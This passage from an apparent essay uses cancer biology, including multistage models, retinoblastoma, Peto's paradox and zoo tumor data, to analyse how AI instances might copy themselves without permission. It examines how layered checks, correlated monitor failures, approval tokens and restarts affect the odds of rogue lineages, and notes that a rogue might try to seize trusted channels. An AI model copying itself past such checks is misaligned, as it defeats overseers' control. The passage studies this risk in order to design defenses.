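The operator could find out which channel is responsible by giving a faulty instance's notes to the successors of a healthy one, and vice versa. Biologists similarly move young animals to foster parents to separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing.

A large test can be informative even if it finds no inherited faults. If none of 3,000 successors inherits the fault, the chance of inheritance, h, is probably below 1 in 1,000, by the statistical rule of three. The fault could then spread only if it gave an instance more than a thousand times the usual number of successors.

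The ratio that biologists use to find driver mutations would also work on a live system. The operator would estimate from the handoffs how often the notes acquire changes that affect copying, and how often they acquire changes that make no difference, such as rewording. If the changes that affect copying become more common relative to the others than those estimates predict, selection is probably under way.

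The operator would have to repeat these tests after every new round of training. A system that passed when its instances shared only notes could fail once their work was used to update the weights.

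## How many checks must fail before a copy goes rogue?

An inherited fault does little harm while other checks still stop the instances that carry it. Similarly, many cells in healthy skin and esophagus carry driver mutations, but few give rise to cancer, so one mutation usually isn't enough. Since the 1950s, researchers have tried to estimate how many changes a cell needs to become cancerous, mostly from how cancer rates rise with age.

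### Counting steps from the age curve

Suppose a cell turns malignant only after k particular changes, each of which happens at a small, constant rate u per year.

1. By age t, the chance that a cell has any given one of the changes is about ut.
2. If the changes are independent, the chance that it has all k is about (ut)^k.
3. In a tissue with N such cells, the chance that at least one cell has them all is about N(ut)^k, provided this comes out well below 1.

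If the changes must happen in a fixed order, we divide by k!, the number of possible orders. The yearly cancer rate is the slope of this curve, so it grows as t^(k−1). A review, *Cancer models, genomic instability and somatic cellular Darwinian evolution*, gives the version in which each change has its own rate:

N × u₁ × u₂ × … × u_k × t^(k−1) / (k−1)!

With seven changes, the rate rises as the sixth power of age and is 64 times as high at 70 as at 35.

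*The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis* (Armitage and Doll, 1954) tested this on deaths from 17 types of cancer among people aged 25 to 74 in England and Wales. Armitage and Doll plotted the logarithm of the death rate against the logarithm of age, which turns a power law into a straight line whose slope is the power. For cancers of the esophagus, stomach, colon, rectum and pancreas, the slopes fell between 4.97 and 6.48, which suggests six or seven changes. Lung, breast, prostate and several other cancers fitted less well. Armitage and Doll attributed this to causes that vary over a lifetime or between generations, such as hormones and smoking.

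They also showed that the timing of a cause matters. Anything that speeds up the first of seven changes does the most damage early in life, because the other six still need time to happen. The rate of the last change matters only at the moment the cancer appears. Lung cancer in smokers shows that cells keep the changes they have already accumulated. Its rate rises with roughly the fourth power of the years of smoking, then stays about constant after a person quits. Similarly, repairing a faulty check in an AI system would do little for lines of copies that had already lost that check and were still passing on the loss.

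The age curve is poor evidence for the exact number of steps, though. Armitage and Doll pointed out that fewer than seven changes would be enough if one of them became more frequent with age, and that deaths from strokes and stomach ulcers rise in a similar way. According to Ashley's *The two "hit" and multiple "hit" theories of carcinogenesis* (1969), their later *A Two-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis* (1957) could explain the same death rates with only two changes. In *Single rate-limiting event of carcinogenesis* (2025), Yasui and Liu fitted American cancer rates with a model in which people differ in susceptibility and each person's risk eventually levels off. Ten or thirteen changes generally fitted about as well as seven.

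Yasui and Liu count from the biology instead and give six to eight essential alterations per cancer. These are changes in what a cell can do, so they don't translate directly into a number of mutations. For example, losing p53 alone disables two safeguards.

The simple formula also leaves out the growth of lines of partly altered cells. If a tissue has 100 million stem cells and a 1 in 20 chance of cancer by age 70, and a cell needs seven changes to become cancerous, then each change would have to happen in a given cell about once in 1,500 years. But the human intestinal crypts that Cagan and colleagues sequenced gain only about one protein-coding mutation every two years. Across some 20,000 genes, that is one per gene in about 44,000 years, which is 30 times too slow. The gap is smaller if a change in any of several genes can serve as the same step. It is much smaller if an early change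 makes the altered line spread, because a line of 1,000 cells has 1,000 times as many chances as a single cell to acquire the next change.

Yasui and Liu argue that the last step is by far the hardest. They cite a study that found an average of 13 early precancerous growths per cubic centimeter of pancreas, or hundreds in the whole organ, although most people never get pancreatic cancer. Their own evidence comes from 140,566 people who had cancer in one kidney. Of these, 2,316 later developed it in the other, at a rate that stayed constant for decades, whatever their age at the first diagnosis. The formula predicts a constant rate when only one change remains. If they are right, most of the earlier safeguards in these organs have already failed, and one provides nearly all the remaining protection. An AI operator who has never seen a rogue lineage therefore can't conclude that all the checks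 are working.

### Starting life one step down

The number of failures is much clearer in retinoblastoma, a childhood eye cancer. It affects about 1 in 20,000 young children, and roughly 40 percent of cases have a genetic basis (Cowell, 1991, *The genetics of retinoblastoma*). Children who inherit one broken copy of RB1 usually get tumors earlier and in both eyes, while other cases usually involve a single tumor.

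In 1971 Alfred Knudson proposed that every case of retinoblastoma takes two events, and that carriers inherit the first. *The ninth Gordon Hamilton-Fairley memorial lecture. Hereditary cancers* describes the evidence. The number of tumors per carrier fitted a Poisson distribution with an average of three, as expected if tumors arise from rare independent events. That distribution implies that about 5 percent of carriers get no tumor, though Cowell puts the real figure at about 10 percent. Knudson also plotted the share of patients not yet diagnosed at each age. For cases in both eyes, the share fell in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as expected if each child needs only one more event. For cases in one eye the line curved, which fits two events.

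We can use the multistage formula to check how much the inherited mutation matters. *Theoretical Study of Retinoblastoma in the Hereditary and Non-hereditary Processes* puts the number of retinal cells at risk at about a million. If carriers average three tumors, each cell has about a 3 in a million chance of losing its remaining good copy. A child born with two good copies then needs both losses in one cell, and the expected number of such cells is

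1,000,000 × (3/1,000,000)² = 0.000009

or about 1 in 110,000. The real rate of non-hereditary cases is nearer 1 in 33,000, from Cowell's figures. The theoretical study itself expects closer to one second hit per carrier than three, which would widen the gap to a factor of about 30. Some of the gap probably comes from the growth of the retina, since a cell that loses one copy early passes the loss to many descendants. Even so, carriers are thousands of times more likely than other children to get the disease.

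Biologists still argue about whether two losses are enough to cause cancer. *Second hit impels oncogenesis of retinoblastoma* used retinal tissue grown from patients' cells and concluded that losing both copies of RB1 is sufficient to produce tumors. But it also reports an earlier proposal that two losses produce only a benign growth, which needs further mutations to become malignant. *Analysis of pathogenic variants in retinoblastoma* found an RB1 mutation that changed how cells behaved even when a normal copy was present. In that case, a single mutated copy may be enough, because the faulty protein seems to override the normal one, which leaves the backup copy little use.

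In an AI system, the equivalent of an inherited RB1 mutation is a flaw in the saved state, because every instance started from that state lacks a check from the beginning.

### Independent checks and common causes

All the numbers in this part are invented. Suppose a system runs a million instances. Each must get past three checks to copy itself without permission, and each check fails in one instance in a thousand, independently of the others. The expected number of rogues is

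1,000,000 × (1/1,000)³ = 0.001

A common-cause failure that defeats all the checks together in one instance in a million adds one expected rogue. The cause might be a document that makes the single model running all three checks give wrong answers, or an error in a list of authorized instances that all three use.

| Number of checks | Expected rogues, independent failures only | Expected rogues, with the common cause |
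|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 1.001 |
| 4 | 0.000001 | 1.000001 |

Adding a second check is very worthwhile. After the third, adding more checks of this kind achieves almost nothing, but making the checks more independent still helps a lot, because halving the common-cause rate would halve the number of rogue copies.

An expected value of one can also come with very different risks. If the common cause affects each instance independently, there is about a 63 percent chance of at least one rogue and rarely more than four. If instead all the instances share a flaw, with a one in a million chance that something triggers it in all of them at once, the expected number of rogues is still one, but the system almost always has none and very occasionally has a million. Monitoring that could easily handle four rogues might be useless against a million, especially if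 the monitors have the flaw too.

Failures can also be partly related, without a single cause behind all of them. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, adapts control circuits from gene regulation to AI agents and works out this case. Banu considers an agent that proposes actions and a second agent that must approve them, but the same formula applies to two checks. If one misses a fault with probability p and the other with probability q, both miss it with probability

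pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

where ρ is the correlation between the two misses. It is 0 if they are independent and, when p and q are equal, 1 if they always happen together. The table uses a one in a thousand miss rate for each check.

| Correlation | Faults that get past both checks, per million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 101 |
| 1 | 1,000 |

A correlation of only 0.01 makes the pair of checks miss 11 times as many faults as they would if they were independent. The second check then misses 1.1 percent of the faults that got past the first, instead of 0.1 percent. An operator would have a hard time noticing this, because telling the two cases apart would take about a million planted faults, of which about 11 would get through instead of 1.

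Correlations like this are likely in practice. Banu cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. Checks that share a model, a prompt or evidence probably fail together even more often. Banu recommends varying these and using some checks that don't rely on a language model. For example, ordinary software can limit the number of running instances. It can have bugs, but it isn't vulnerable to persuasion by an instance.

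### When one loss is enough

Bostrom's replicating robots have only one brake, so a single loss is enough for one to go rogue. Retinoblastoma is fairly close to this, since a cell in a young, growing retina must lose both copies of one brake gene. The common cancers of adults seem to need more losses.

With three independent checks, an instance that loses one still has two. Whether the loss stays harmless depends partly on whether it speeds up copying. Suppose it lets an instance start 10 percent more helpers per generation than its neighbors, and the helpers inherit it. After 100 generations, the line has about 14,000 members for each member of an ordinary line. If a second check fails in one instance in a thousand each generation, about 14 of those members will lose it in the next generation. Each check was supposed to make a rogue a thousand times less likely, but the line's growth has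 more than cancelled out one of them.

Time has a similar effect even if the line doesn't grow. Suppose each of the three checks depends on an entry in an instance's notes, and each handoff to a successor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dropping any given entry. This is the multistage model with handoffs in place of years. Among a million lines of instances, the expected number that have lost all three checks is 0.001 after one handoff, about 1 after ten, and about 860 after a hundred. A common cause that removes all three checks at once in one line per million at each handoff would affect only about 100 lines after a hundred handoffs. So in lines that run for a long time without a clean restart, independent failures can become the larger problem again. Restarting from the saved state resets the count to zero, as long as the saved state has all three checks.

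With extra checks, losing one is harmless if the loss gives that line of copies no advantage and something restores the missing check before the others fail. Checks in software outside the instances are even better, because no instance's notes can weaken them.

### Checks that stop a copy unless it passes

A train's dead man's switch applies the brakes when the driver lets go of the control. Carlson (2019), in *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, says that the checkpoints in a dividing cell work on the same principle. A checkpoint blocks the next stage of division by default, rather than only after a sign of damage, and the cell has to pass a series of tests to silence the blocking signal.

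Not dividing by default protects a cell when a clearance signal is missing, but it helps less when the checkpoint itself is missing. A healthy cell that gets no growth signals doesn't divide, but one that has lost both copies of RB1 no longer needs those signals. By contrast, a cell that lost the machinery for copying its DNA would stop dividing, and its line would end. A designer who wants broken checks to be safe should likewise make each check supply something a copy can't start without.

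Carlson proposes building such checkpoints into the development of artificial general intelligence, with the rules and records stored on a blockchain, a ledger shared across many computers that is hard to alter secretly. Components would shut down or refuse to run if any party to an agreement detected a violation, and identity certificates would expire unless renewed. A new generation of AI would need licenses from the previous one for key components. These rules don't handle a single dominant AI, so Carlson also suggests a population of perhaps 500 competing AIs that must reach a consensus before the next generation can unlock the technology it needs.

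Banu has written software with two controls of this general kind, and they would probably fail differently. One, modeled on the checkpoint that pRB controls, compares an agent's stored configuration with a reference copy before each stage of work and halts the agent if the configuration is corrupt. Because this control steps in only when it finds corruption, an agent without it would presumably run as usual. The other is the approval design, where an agent can't act without a token from a second agent. If the second agent breaks down and sends no token, the first agent can't act.

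The approval design depends on its protection against forgery. Banu proves that an instance can't promote its own messages to a higher level of trust if the system labels each message by the channel it came through, regardless of its contents. The proof assumes that no attacker can take over a trusted channel, but a capable rogue would presumably try to.

Banu also proves that an agent must eventually stop if every step uses at least a fixed amount of a budget that never refills. By the same reasoning, if starting an instance uses at least one unit and a line shares a fixed budget of 1,000 units, the line can never start more than 1,000 instances, even if every other check fails. This limit no longer holds if a rogue copy can refill the budget or get computing power elsewhere.

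The evidence that these designs work is thin. Carlson proposes a design but reports no experiments. Banu's tests mostly used simulated faults, and Banu says they don't estimate how often real systems fail. In those tests, integrity checks on stored data recovered corrupted data every time, but checks for malicious instructions missed many attacks, though they raised few false alarms. Banu compares cancer to agents stuck in endless loops, such as two that keep thanking each other, not to unauthorized copying.

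Stopping by default also blocks legitimate work. If a new copy must pass 20 separate checks and each wrongly rejects one request in a thousand, about 2 percent of valid requests will fail. Carlson's population of 500 AIs has a more serious weakness if they all run on the same weights. Carlson relies on the AIs competing with one another, but 500 instances of one model with the same goal might all approve the same faulty successor for the same reason.

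## Does cancer rise with body size and lifespan?

In the multistage formula, the chance of cancer is proportional to the number of cells and to a power of the time they have had to become cancerous. Taken at face value, the formula predicts that big, long-lived animals should get far more cancer than small, short-lived ones. Pessimists about AI reason similarly when they say that enough copies running for long enough must produce a rogue lineage. Animals differ enormously in size and lifespan, so we can check how well this reasoning holds for cancer.

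### Peto's calculation

The statistician Richard Peto compared people with mice in *Epidemiology, multistage models, and short-term mutagenicity tests* (1977, reprinted 2016). He wrote that a man has 1,000 times as many cells as a mouse and lives at least 30 times as long, yet the chances of cancer in the two species seem to be "not vastly different" (quoted in Leonard Nunney, *The real war on cancer*, 2012).

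If each change happens at the same rate in human and mouse cells, and both need the same number of changes, k, the multistage formula makes the human risk larger by a factor of

1,000 × 30^k

| Changes needed (k) | Human risk as a multiple of mouse risk |
|---|---|
| 2 | 900,000 |
| 4 | 810 million |
| 6 | 729 billion |

Peto asked whether human stem cells could be "1 billion or 1 trillion times more 'cancer proof'" than those of mice, the range implied if cancer requires four to six changes in a cell. He found this biologically implausible, because human DNA seemed no more resistant to mutation in the laboratory than mouse DNA. He presumed that whatever allowed humans to grow big and live long had also lowered their cancer risk.

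The formula works only while the risk is small. If a mouse's lifetime risk is, say, 10 percent, a person's can't be 729 billion times that. The result is easier to understand as the age at which a person would reach a mouse's lifetime risk. With 1,000 times the cells and k = 6, that age is 1/1,000^(1/6) of the mouse's lifespan, or a little under a third of it. If people live 80 years and mice a thirtieth of that, a baby would reach a mouse's lifetime risk at about ten months.

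Nearly all of the predicted difference comes from lifespan. The extra cells account for a factor of 1,000, and the extra years for a factor of 729 million. For whales, size matters more than lifespan. In *Resolving Peto's paradox*, a later paper, Nunney assumes that a blue whale weighs 150,000 kg and lives 90 years, while a human weighs 60 kg and lives 80. If cancer requires six changes, the whale's risk should be about 5,000 times ours, and size accounts for a factor of 2,500.

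The same puzzle arises between tissues in one body. The paper estimates that the human colon has about 200 million stem cells that each divide 73 times a year, and that the liver has about 300 million that divide less than once a year. If the six changes happened only when cells divide, colon cancer should be well over 100 billion times as common as liver cancer. It is more common in many countries, but by a far smaller factor. The rate of each change, the number of changes needed or both must therefore differ between tissues, and they could differ between species too.

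### Tall people and large dogs

Within a species, cancer risk seems to rise with the number of cells. Nunney describes an analysis by Green and colleagues that combined 11 large studies and found that overall cancer risk rose by 10 percent in men and 14 percent in women for every extra 10 cm of height.

These figures roughly match the formula's prediction, since it makes risk proportional to the number of cells. A person 175 cm tall probably has 12 to 19 percent more cells than a person 165 cm tall, depending on whether cell number grows with the square or the cube of height.

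Individual types of cancer follow cell number less closely. In the Million Women Study, a large British survey that Green and colleagues also analyzed, risk rose significantly with height for 10 of 17 types of cancer. For each additional 10 cm, risk rose by 32 percent for melanoma, 29 percent for kidney cancer and 26 percent for leukemia, more than cell number alone would explain. Cancers of the mouth and throat were slightly less common in taller women, though chance could account for that. Height is probably also correlated with other causes of cancer.

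Dogs vary much more in size than people do. In a 2011 paper, Fleming, Creevy and Promislow analyzed the deaths of 74,556 North American dogs and found that cancer was least common in smaller breeds. Nunney takes the evidence from dogs and humans as confirmation that larger size raises cancer risk within a species.

Nunney argues that cancer risk need not rise with body size across species, because different species can have different defenses against cancer, while tall and short people have nearly the same ones. When a species evolves a larger body or a longer life, more of its members at first die of cancer before they can breed. Natural selection then favors animals with better defenses until those early deaths are rare again. Nunney therefore predicts that the risk of cancer before reproduction won't depend on a species' size, but that larger members of any one species will always have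 a somewhat higher risk than smaller ones.

### Hundreds of species in zoos

Testing whether larger or longer-lived species get more cancer requires cancer records from many kinds of animals. Zoos have the best records because their vets routinely perform a necropsy (an animal autopsy) when an animal dies.

Vincze, Colchero and colleagues (2021), in *Cancer risk across mammals*, used records on 110,148 adult zoo mammals of 191 species, including post-mortem findings for 11,840 of them. They counted an animal as a cancer case only if the vet judged that cancer had contributed to its death. In 47 species no animal had died of cancer. The highest share of deaths involving cancer was 57 percent, in the kowari, a small Australian marsupial.

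Larger species had slightly lower cancer mortality and longer-lived species had slightly higher mortality, but neither trend was statistically significant. For an animal with a life expectancy of 27 years, the modeled risk was 3.82 percent at a body weight of 1 kg and 2.86 percent at 1,024 kg. Mortality rose from 2.80 percent at a life expectancy of 16 years to 3.72 percent at 32. The paper gives this increase as about 25 percent, but measured from the lower figure it is about a third. Body mass accounted for less than 1 percent of the differences between species, and life expectancy for about 3 percent.

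Other characteristics mattered more than body size or lifespan. Carnivores, especially those that eat other mammals, had the highest cancer mortality. Hoofed animals such as antelopes and deer had the lowest, although many of them are large. Vincze and colleagues found no cancer deaths among 196 blackbuck, an Indian antelope, or among 213 Patagonian maras, which are long-legged rodents.

The next large study, *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), led by Zachary Compton, had a different result. It used 16,049 necropsies of 292 species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians. The records came from 99 institutions and included at least 20 necropsies per species, according to the American Association for Cancer Research report *Bigger, Heavier Animals May Get More Cancer Than Others*. In the median species, 4.89 percent of animals had a tumor and 3.2 percent had a malignant one.

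In this study, heavier species did have more tumors. In an earlier version, also titled *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates*, the share of animals with any tumor rose by 2.1 percentage points for each tenfold increase in body mass, or about 6 points for a thousandfold increase. The share with a malignant tumor rose by 0.65 points per tenfold increase, but chance could easily have produced that trend. In the published version, malignant tumors were also more common in heavier species, but only after the analysis accounted for pregnancy length. Animals with longer pregnancies had fewer malignant tumors and tend to be larger, so pregnancy length had masked part of the effect of size.

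Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, reanalyzed these same necropsy data for the 263 species whose body sizes they could obtain (90 mammals, 79 birds, 63 lizards and snakes, and 31 amphibians). Most earlier studies had divided each species' number of cancers by its number of necropsies and analyzed the percentages. Butler and colleagues modeled the number of cancers directly, because a percentage doesn't show how many animals were examined. One cancer in 20 animals and 10 cancers in 200 both come to 5 percent, but the second figure is far more reliable.

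They also allowed for shared ancestry, as the other recent studies did. If four closely related species all have little cancer, they may have inherited the same defense from one ancestor, and would then count as one piece of evidence instead of four. The results exclude 11 species that fitted the model very badly, but including them gave similar results. Cancer rose with body size in all four groups.

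### What a slope of 0.126 means

For birds and mammals, the main part of the model is

ln(expected malignant tumors) = a + b × ln(necropsies) + 0.126 × ln(body mass)

where ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are numbers that the model estimates from the data. Each species also gets an adjustment for its ancestry. If we hold the number of necropsies fixed, this makes the expected number of cancers proportional to body mass to the power of 0.126.

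Butler and colleagues used natural logarithms, so a species 1,000 times as heavy as another should have 1,000^0.126, or about 2.4 times, as many animals with malignant tumors. If they had used base-10 logarithms for body mass, the same slope would have meant only about 1.5 times as many.

The model gives a 95 percent chance that the true slope is between 0.029 and 0.221. The table converts the estimate and both ends of this interval into cancer rates. The last column is for the slope that the multistage formula predicts if every species has the same defenses and lifespan. In that case, the formula makes risk proportional to the number of cells.

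| Increase in body mass | Slope 0.029 | Slope 0.126 | Slope 0.221 | Slope 1 (formula) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.02 times the cancer | 1.09 | 1.17 | 2 |
| 10 times | 1.07 | 1.34 | 1.66 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 1,000 |

Even the top of the interval is far from the prediction. For lizards, snakes and amphibians, the slope was 0.403, using body length instead of mass. If mass grows with the cube of length, which is only roughly true of snakes, this corresponds to a slope of about 0.13 for mass.

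The gap between prediction and observation is wider for lifespan. If cancer takes six changes, it should rise with the sixth power of lifespan, a slope of 6. Butler and colleagues added each species' maximum lifespan to their model and estimated a slope of −0.212 for malignant tumors in birds and mammals, with an interval from −0.777 to 0.337. They had data for fewer species and caution that the question needs more. Even the top of that interval would mean only about 26 percent more cancer for a doubling of lifespan, while the formula predicts 64 times as much. Vincze and colleagues estimated a cancer risk of 2.80 percent at a life expectancy of 16 years and 3.72 percent at 32 years. Starting from the same 2.80 percent, the formula would predict about 84 percent at 32 years.

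Maximum lifespan is a weak measure because few animals reach it. Vincze and colleagues therefore used the average number of years adults lived, and found almost as little effect.

### Is there still a paradox?

Butler and colleagues concluded that Peto's paradox is false because larger species do get more cancer. This is correct if the paradox is that size and cancer are unrelated across species, which is how they defined it. Vincze and colleagues had also described it as an apparent lack of association across species.

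Several of the researchers behind the earlier zoo studies replied in *Paradoxical indeed* (Compton, Vincze and colleagues, 2025) that Peto had never claimed this. They said his point was that humans don't get many orders of magnitude more cancer than mice, and that a modest rise with size doesn't resolve that puzzle. They noted that Butler and colleagues themselves write that large species evolved without the cancer burden expected for their size.

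The passage that Nunney quotes supports this reading of Peto. The reply is less convincing as a complaint that others were careless, because *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates*, which has the same lead author, had called its own finding that tumors increase with mass "contrary to Peto's paradox".

Simons (2025), in *Peto’s paradox’s relevance is off the scale*, makes the point about magnitude with an invented example. Suppose each cell has a one in a million chance of turning malignant in some period. An animal with C cells then gets cancer with a probability of

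1 − (1 − 0.000001)^C

If each cell independently had a one-in-a-million chance of becoming cancerous, the chance of an animal getting cancer would be about 1 percent with 10,000 cells, 63 percent with a million, and 95 percent with three million. A human has tens of trillions of cells. By comparison, Simons reads Butler and colleagues' result as a rise in cancer from about 2.5 percent to about 7 percent over a roughly 3,000-fold range of body mass. If cancers had increased in proportion to mass, the largest animals would have averaged about 75 each.

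In *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, Lynch (2025) accepts the evidence from both sides. The paradox is false in the strict sense that size has no effect, but it holds in the relaxed sense that large animals get less cancer than their size would suggest. Lynch also attributes some of the confusion to methods. An early study of 36 mammals used a standard regression that ignored shared ancestry, and several later studies used methods that assume normally distributed data, although cancer percentages cluster near zero and can't go below it.

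The two camps largely agree about animals, but they have one real scientific disagreement, over how large species came to have less cancer than expected. Butler and colleagues added up how much the body size of each species' ancestors had changed over evolutionary time. Birds and mammals whose ancestors had changed size faster had less cancer than others of the same size, and accounting for this raised the model's slope on body mass from 0.126 to 0.158. They estimate that this history cut the Asian elephant's expected malignancy by 56 percent and that of the long-haired fruit bat, which is over 30,000 times smaller, by 12 percent.

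Compton and colleagues object that the measure doesn't distinguish growing from shrinking. A small species that shrank quickly from a large ancestor would score highly, and it might have low cancer rates only because it still had the ancestor's defenses. A species that grew very fast might for a while have been too large for its defenses. Butler and colleagues did find that larger species tended to score higher, so growth probably accounts for much of the pattern.

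Another criticism concerns the prediction. Simons concedes that nobody knows the exact shape of the expected curve, though he thinks it must be steep. The 1,000 × 30^k calculation holds the rate and number of changes constant across species, but Cagan and colleagues found far slower mutation in long-lived mammals. *Size, longevity and cancer* (2016) argues that the paradox is circular because animals could become large and long-lived only if their cells already resisted cancer. So it shouldn't surprise us that the large, long-lived animals we see today resist it.

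The objection to the word "paradox" is fair, but the calculation is still useful because it estimates how much the defenses of large animals must have improved. That improvement is large, even if the multistage formula exaggerates it.

### The limits of zoo records

*Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (Dujon, Biro and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the main zoo datasets with one method, which treats each necropsy as a yes-or-no result. The answer depended on which cancers the data counted. In mammals, larger species had slightly more malignant tumors, as Butler and colleagues had found. But in the data from Vincze and colleagues, which count only cancers that contributed to death, larger species had slightly fewer.

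These results needn't conflict. A tumor of a given size takes up a smaller share of a large body, so it may be less likely to kill. Large zoo animals may also get better care. Either factor could make a large animal more likely to have a cancer and less likely to die of it.

The team then tested how much the results depended on the number of necropsies per species. They kept the share of animals with cancer in each species fixed, shuffled the necropsy counts among the species, and reran the analysis, doing this 50 times for each dataset.

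| Dataset | Result | Runs with a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant tumors, mammals | More in larger species | 42 of 50 |
| Malignant tumors, birds (two overlapping datasets) | More in larger species | 8 and 12 of 50 |
| Deaths from cancer, mammals (two measures) | Fewer in larger species | 45 and 30 of 50 |

If the evidence were solid, the results should depend little on which species have the most records. Dujon and colleagues conclude that the data can't yet confirm or reject Peto's paradox.

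Cancer rates are hard to compare across species partly because cancer is uncommon and the samples are small. In *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates*, the median species had malignant tumors in 3.2 percent of animals. A sample of 20 necropsies from such a species would contain no cases about 52 percent of the time. *Lifetime cancer prevalence and life history traits in mammals*, an earlier study of 37 species at the San Diego Zoo, recorded no tumors in 13 moose, but there would be about a 1 in 4 chance of that even if the true rate were 10 percent. The same study found tumors in 17 of 28 Virginia opossums, so some species clearly get a lot of cancer, but identifying a species that gets none would take hundreds of necropsies.

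Captivity also changes animals' diet, exercise and breeding, and protects them from predators. Butler and colleagues point out that captivity typically extends the lifespan of small, short-lived species by a larger proportion than that of long-lived ones. A mouse-sized animal that would have died young in the wild may reach an age at which there was little selection for cancer defenses. This would raise the cancer rates of small species and make the effect of size look smaller than it is.

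Records also differ in what they leave out. Vincze and colleagues say that their records probably miss leukemias and early cancers, and the records don't give tumor types. Combining all types could mislead, because cancers differ in how many changes they need. Body mass is also only a stand-in for the numbers the formula needs: how many cells can become cancerous and how often they divide. Dujon and colleagues say that a proper test would compare each species' observed cancer rate with a prediction based on those numbers, but that they are unknown for most species.

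These weaknesses matter a lot when asking whether the slope on body mass is slightly above or slightly below zero, but less for Peto's question. For a true slope of 1 to appear as 0.126, errors would have to hide a roughly 400-fold difference in cancer rates between species 1,000 times apart in mass, and several teams using different records and methods would all have to make errors of about that size. Dujon and colleagues themselves expect better data to show that larger species get less cancer than their cell numbers predict.

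### More copies and more time in an AI system

The animal data count against the simplest form of the pessimists' argument, that more copies and more time mean more rogue lineages. Each cell is a chance for something to go wrong, and a mammal 1,000 times as heavy as another has roughly 1,000 times as many cells. It gets only about 2.4 times as much cancer, so its risk per cell must be about 420 times lower. Heavier animals also tend to live longer, so the difference in risk per cell per year is even larger. The number of chances alone doesn't determine the total risk, because the risk per chance can fall as the number grows.

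The data don't support the idea that the risk per cell falls automatically as the number of cells grows. Larger people and larger dogs have more cells than smaller ones but the same defenses, and they get more cancer. An operator who goes from 10,000 instances to 10 million without changing the safeguards is in the same position. If each instance has a one in a million chance per year of starting a rogue lineage, the expected number of new rogue lineages rises from one per century to ten per year.

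| | Expected rogue lineages per year |
|---|---|
| 10,000 instances | 0.01, or one in a century |
| 10 million instances, same safeguards | 10 |
| 10 million instances, risk per instance 420 times lower | 0.024, or one in about 42 years |

The middle row assumes that instances fail independently, which may not be true if they share weights.

Species also evolved their better defenses in a way that an AI operator wouldn't want to copy. According to Nunney, cancer had to kill young animals before selection could improve a species' defenses, and the species that failed to adapt are no longer around to count. An operator building a much larger system than anyone has run before would have to improve the safeguards in advance, without many earlier failures to learn from.

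An AI system has a better way of dealing with time, because restarting from a sound saved state, without the old notes, resets the count of lost checks. If a line of instances runs for a total time T and restarts after every period s, the chance that it loses all k checks during one period is proportional to s^k, and there are T/s periods. The total risk is therefore proportional to

(T/s) × s^k = T × s^(k−1)

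as long as it is small. With three checks and 1,000 handoffs, a line that restarts every 10 handoffs runs 10,000 times less risk than one that never restarts. The risk also grows only in proportion to the total time, so running twice as long merely doubles it. Animals can't do this within their own lives.

An operator could also measure the slope for a real system, as Butler and colleagues did for animals, by counting incidents in fleets of different sizes. The difficulty would be the same as with the moose. If a company has run 1,000 instances for a year without a rogue copy, the true risk could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 per instance per year. A million instances with the same safeguards could then produce up to 3,000 rogue lineages a year.

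## How large animals got better defenses, and whether one AI system could

Larger species get far less cancer than expected from their number of cells, so biologists have looked for better defenses in animals that seem to get little cancer for their size or age. Elephants, bowhead whales and naked mole-rats are among the best studied, and each seems to rely on a different defense.

### Extra copies of TP53 in elephants

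A person has two copies of the tumor-suppressor gene TP53, one from each parent. Abegglen, Caulin and colleagues (2015) report in *Potential Mechanisms for Cancer Resistance in Elephants* that an African elephant has at least 40, 20 from each parent. In each set of 20, one copy has the usual structure and the other 19 are retrogenes, which form when a cell turns a gene's RNA message back into DNA and inserts it elsewhere in the genome.

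The team exposed white blood cells to radiation and measured how many more had died by apoptosis 18 hours later than would have died without it.

| Source of the cells | Copies of TP53 | Extra cells dead after radiation |
|---|---|---|
| People with Li-Fraumeni syndrome | 1 working copy | 2.7% |
| Healthy people | 2 | 7.2% |
| African elephant | 40 | 14.6% |

Li-Fraumeni syndrome is an inherited condition that gives people a lifetime cancer risk of more than 90 percent. The elephant figure comes from a single animal tested three times, but cells from six Asian elephants also died about twice as readily as human cells. Radiation broke the DNA of human and elephant cells about equally, so elephant cells seem to kill themselves in response to less damage.

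Abegglen and colleagues calculated that an elephant, with about 100 times as many cells as a person, needs a mutation rate only 2.17 times lower to cancel out the extra cancer risk. They suggest that doubling the rate of cell death could account for this reduction. The multistage formula gives nearly the same figure if cancer takes six changes, since 100^(1/6) is about 2.15.

That is probably too generous, because doubling the share of damaged cells that die halves the share that survive only if deaths rise from a third to two thirds. In the Asian elephant test, deaths roughly doubled, from 24 percent of human cells to 51 percent of elephant cells, but survivors fell only from 76 percent to 49 percent. If radiation is a fair guide, each change would be about 1.5 times rarer, which together would offset roughly 14 times as many cells. Something else would have to account for the rest.

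Experiments by Sulak and colleagues, summarized in *How elephants beat cancer*, give better evidence that the extra copies matter. Elephant cells needed the retrogenes for their stronger response to damage, and mouse cells became more sensitive to damage when the team added the retrogenes. How the retrogenes work is less certain. Some may make no working protein and instead act as decoys for the protein that marks p53 for destruction, which would leave more p53 in the cell. Joshua Schiffman, who helped direct the 2015 work, said in the Los Angeles Times' *What elephants can teach scientists about fighting cancer in humans* (2015) that certainty would require breeding an elephant with no TP53, which nobody is going to do.

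*Enhanced sensitivity, robust p21 activation, and sustained DNA repair responses* suggests that damaged elephant cells can stop dividing and repair themselves, as well as die. *Rapid evolution of genes with anti-cancer functions* found signs of positive selection in 496 genes in the elephant lineage, nearly 4 percent of those it tested, though many of the 496 may have nothing to do with cancer.

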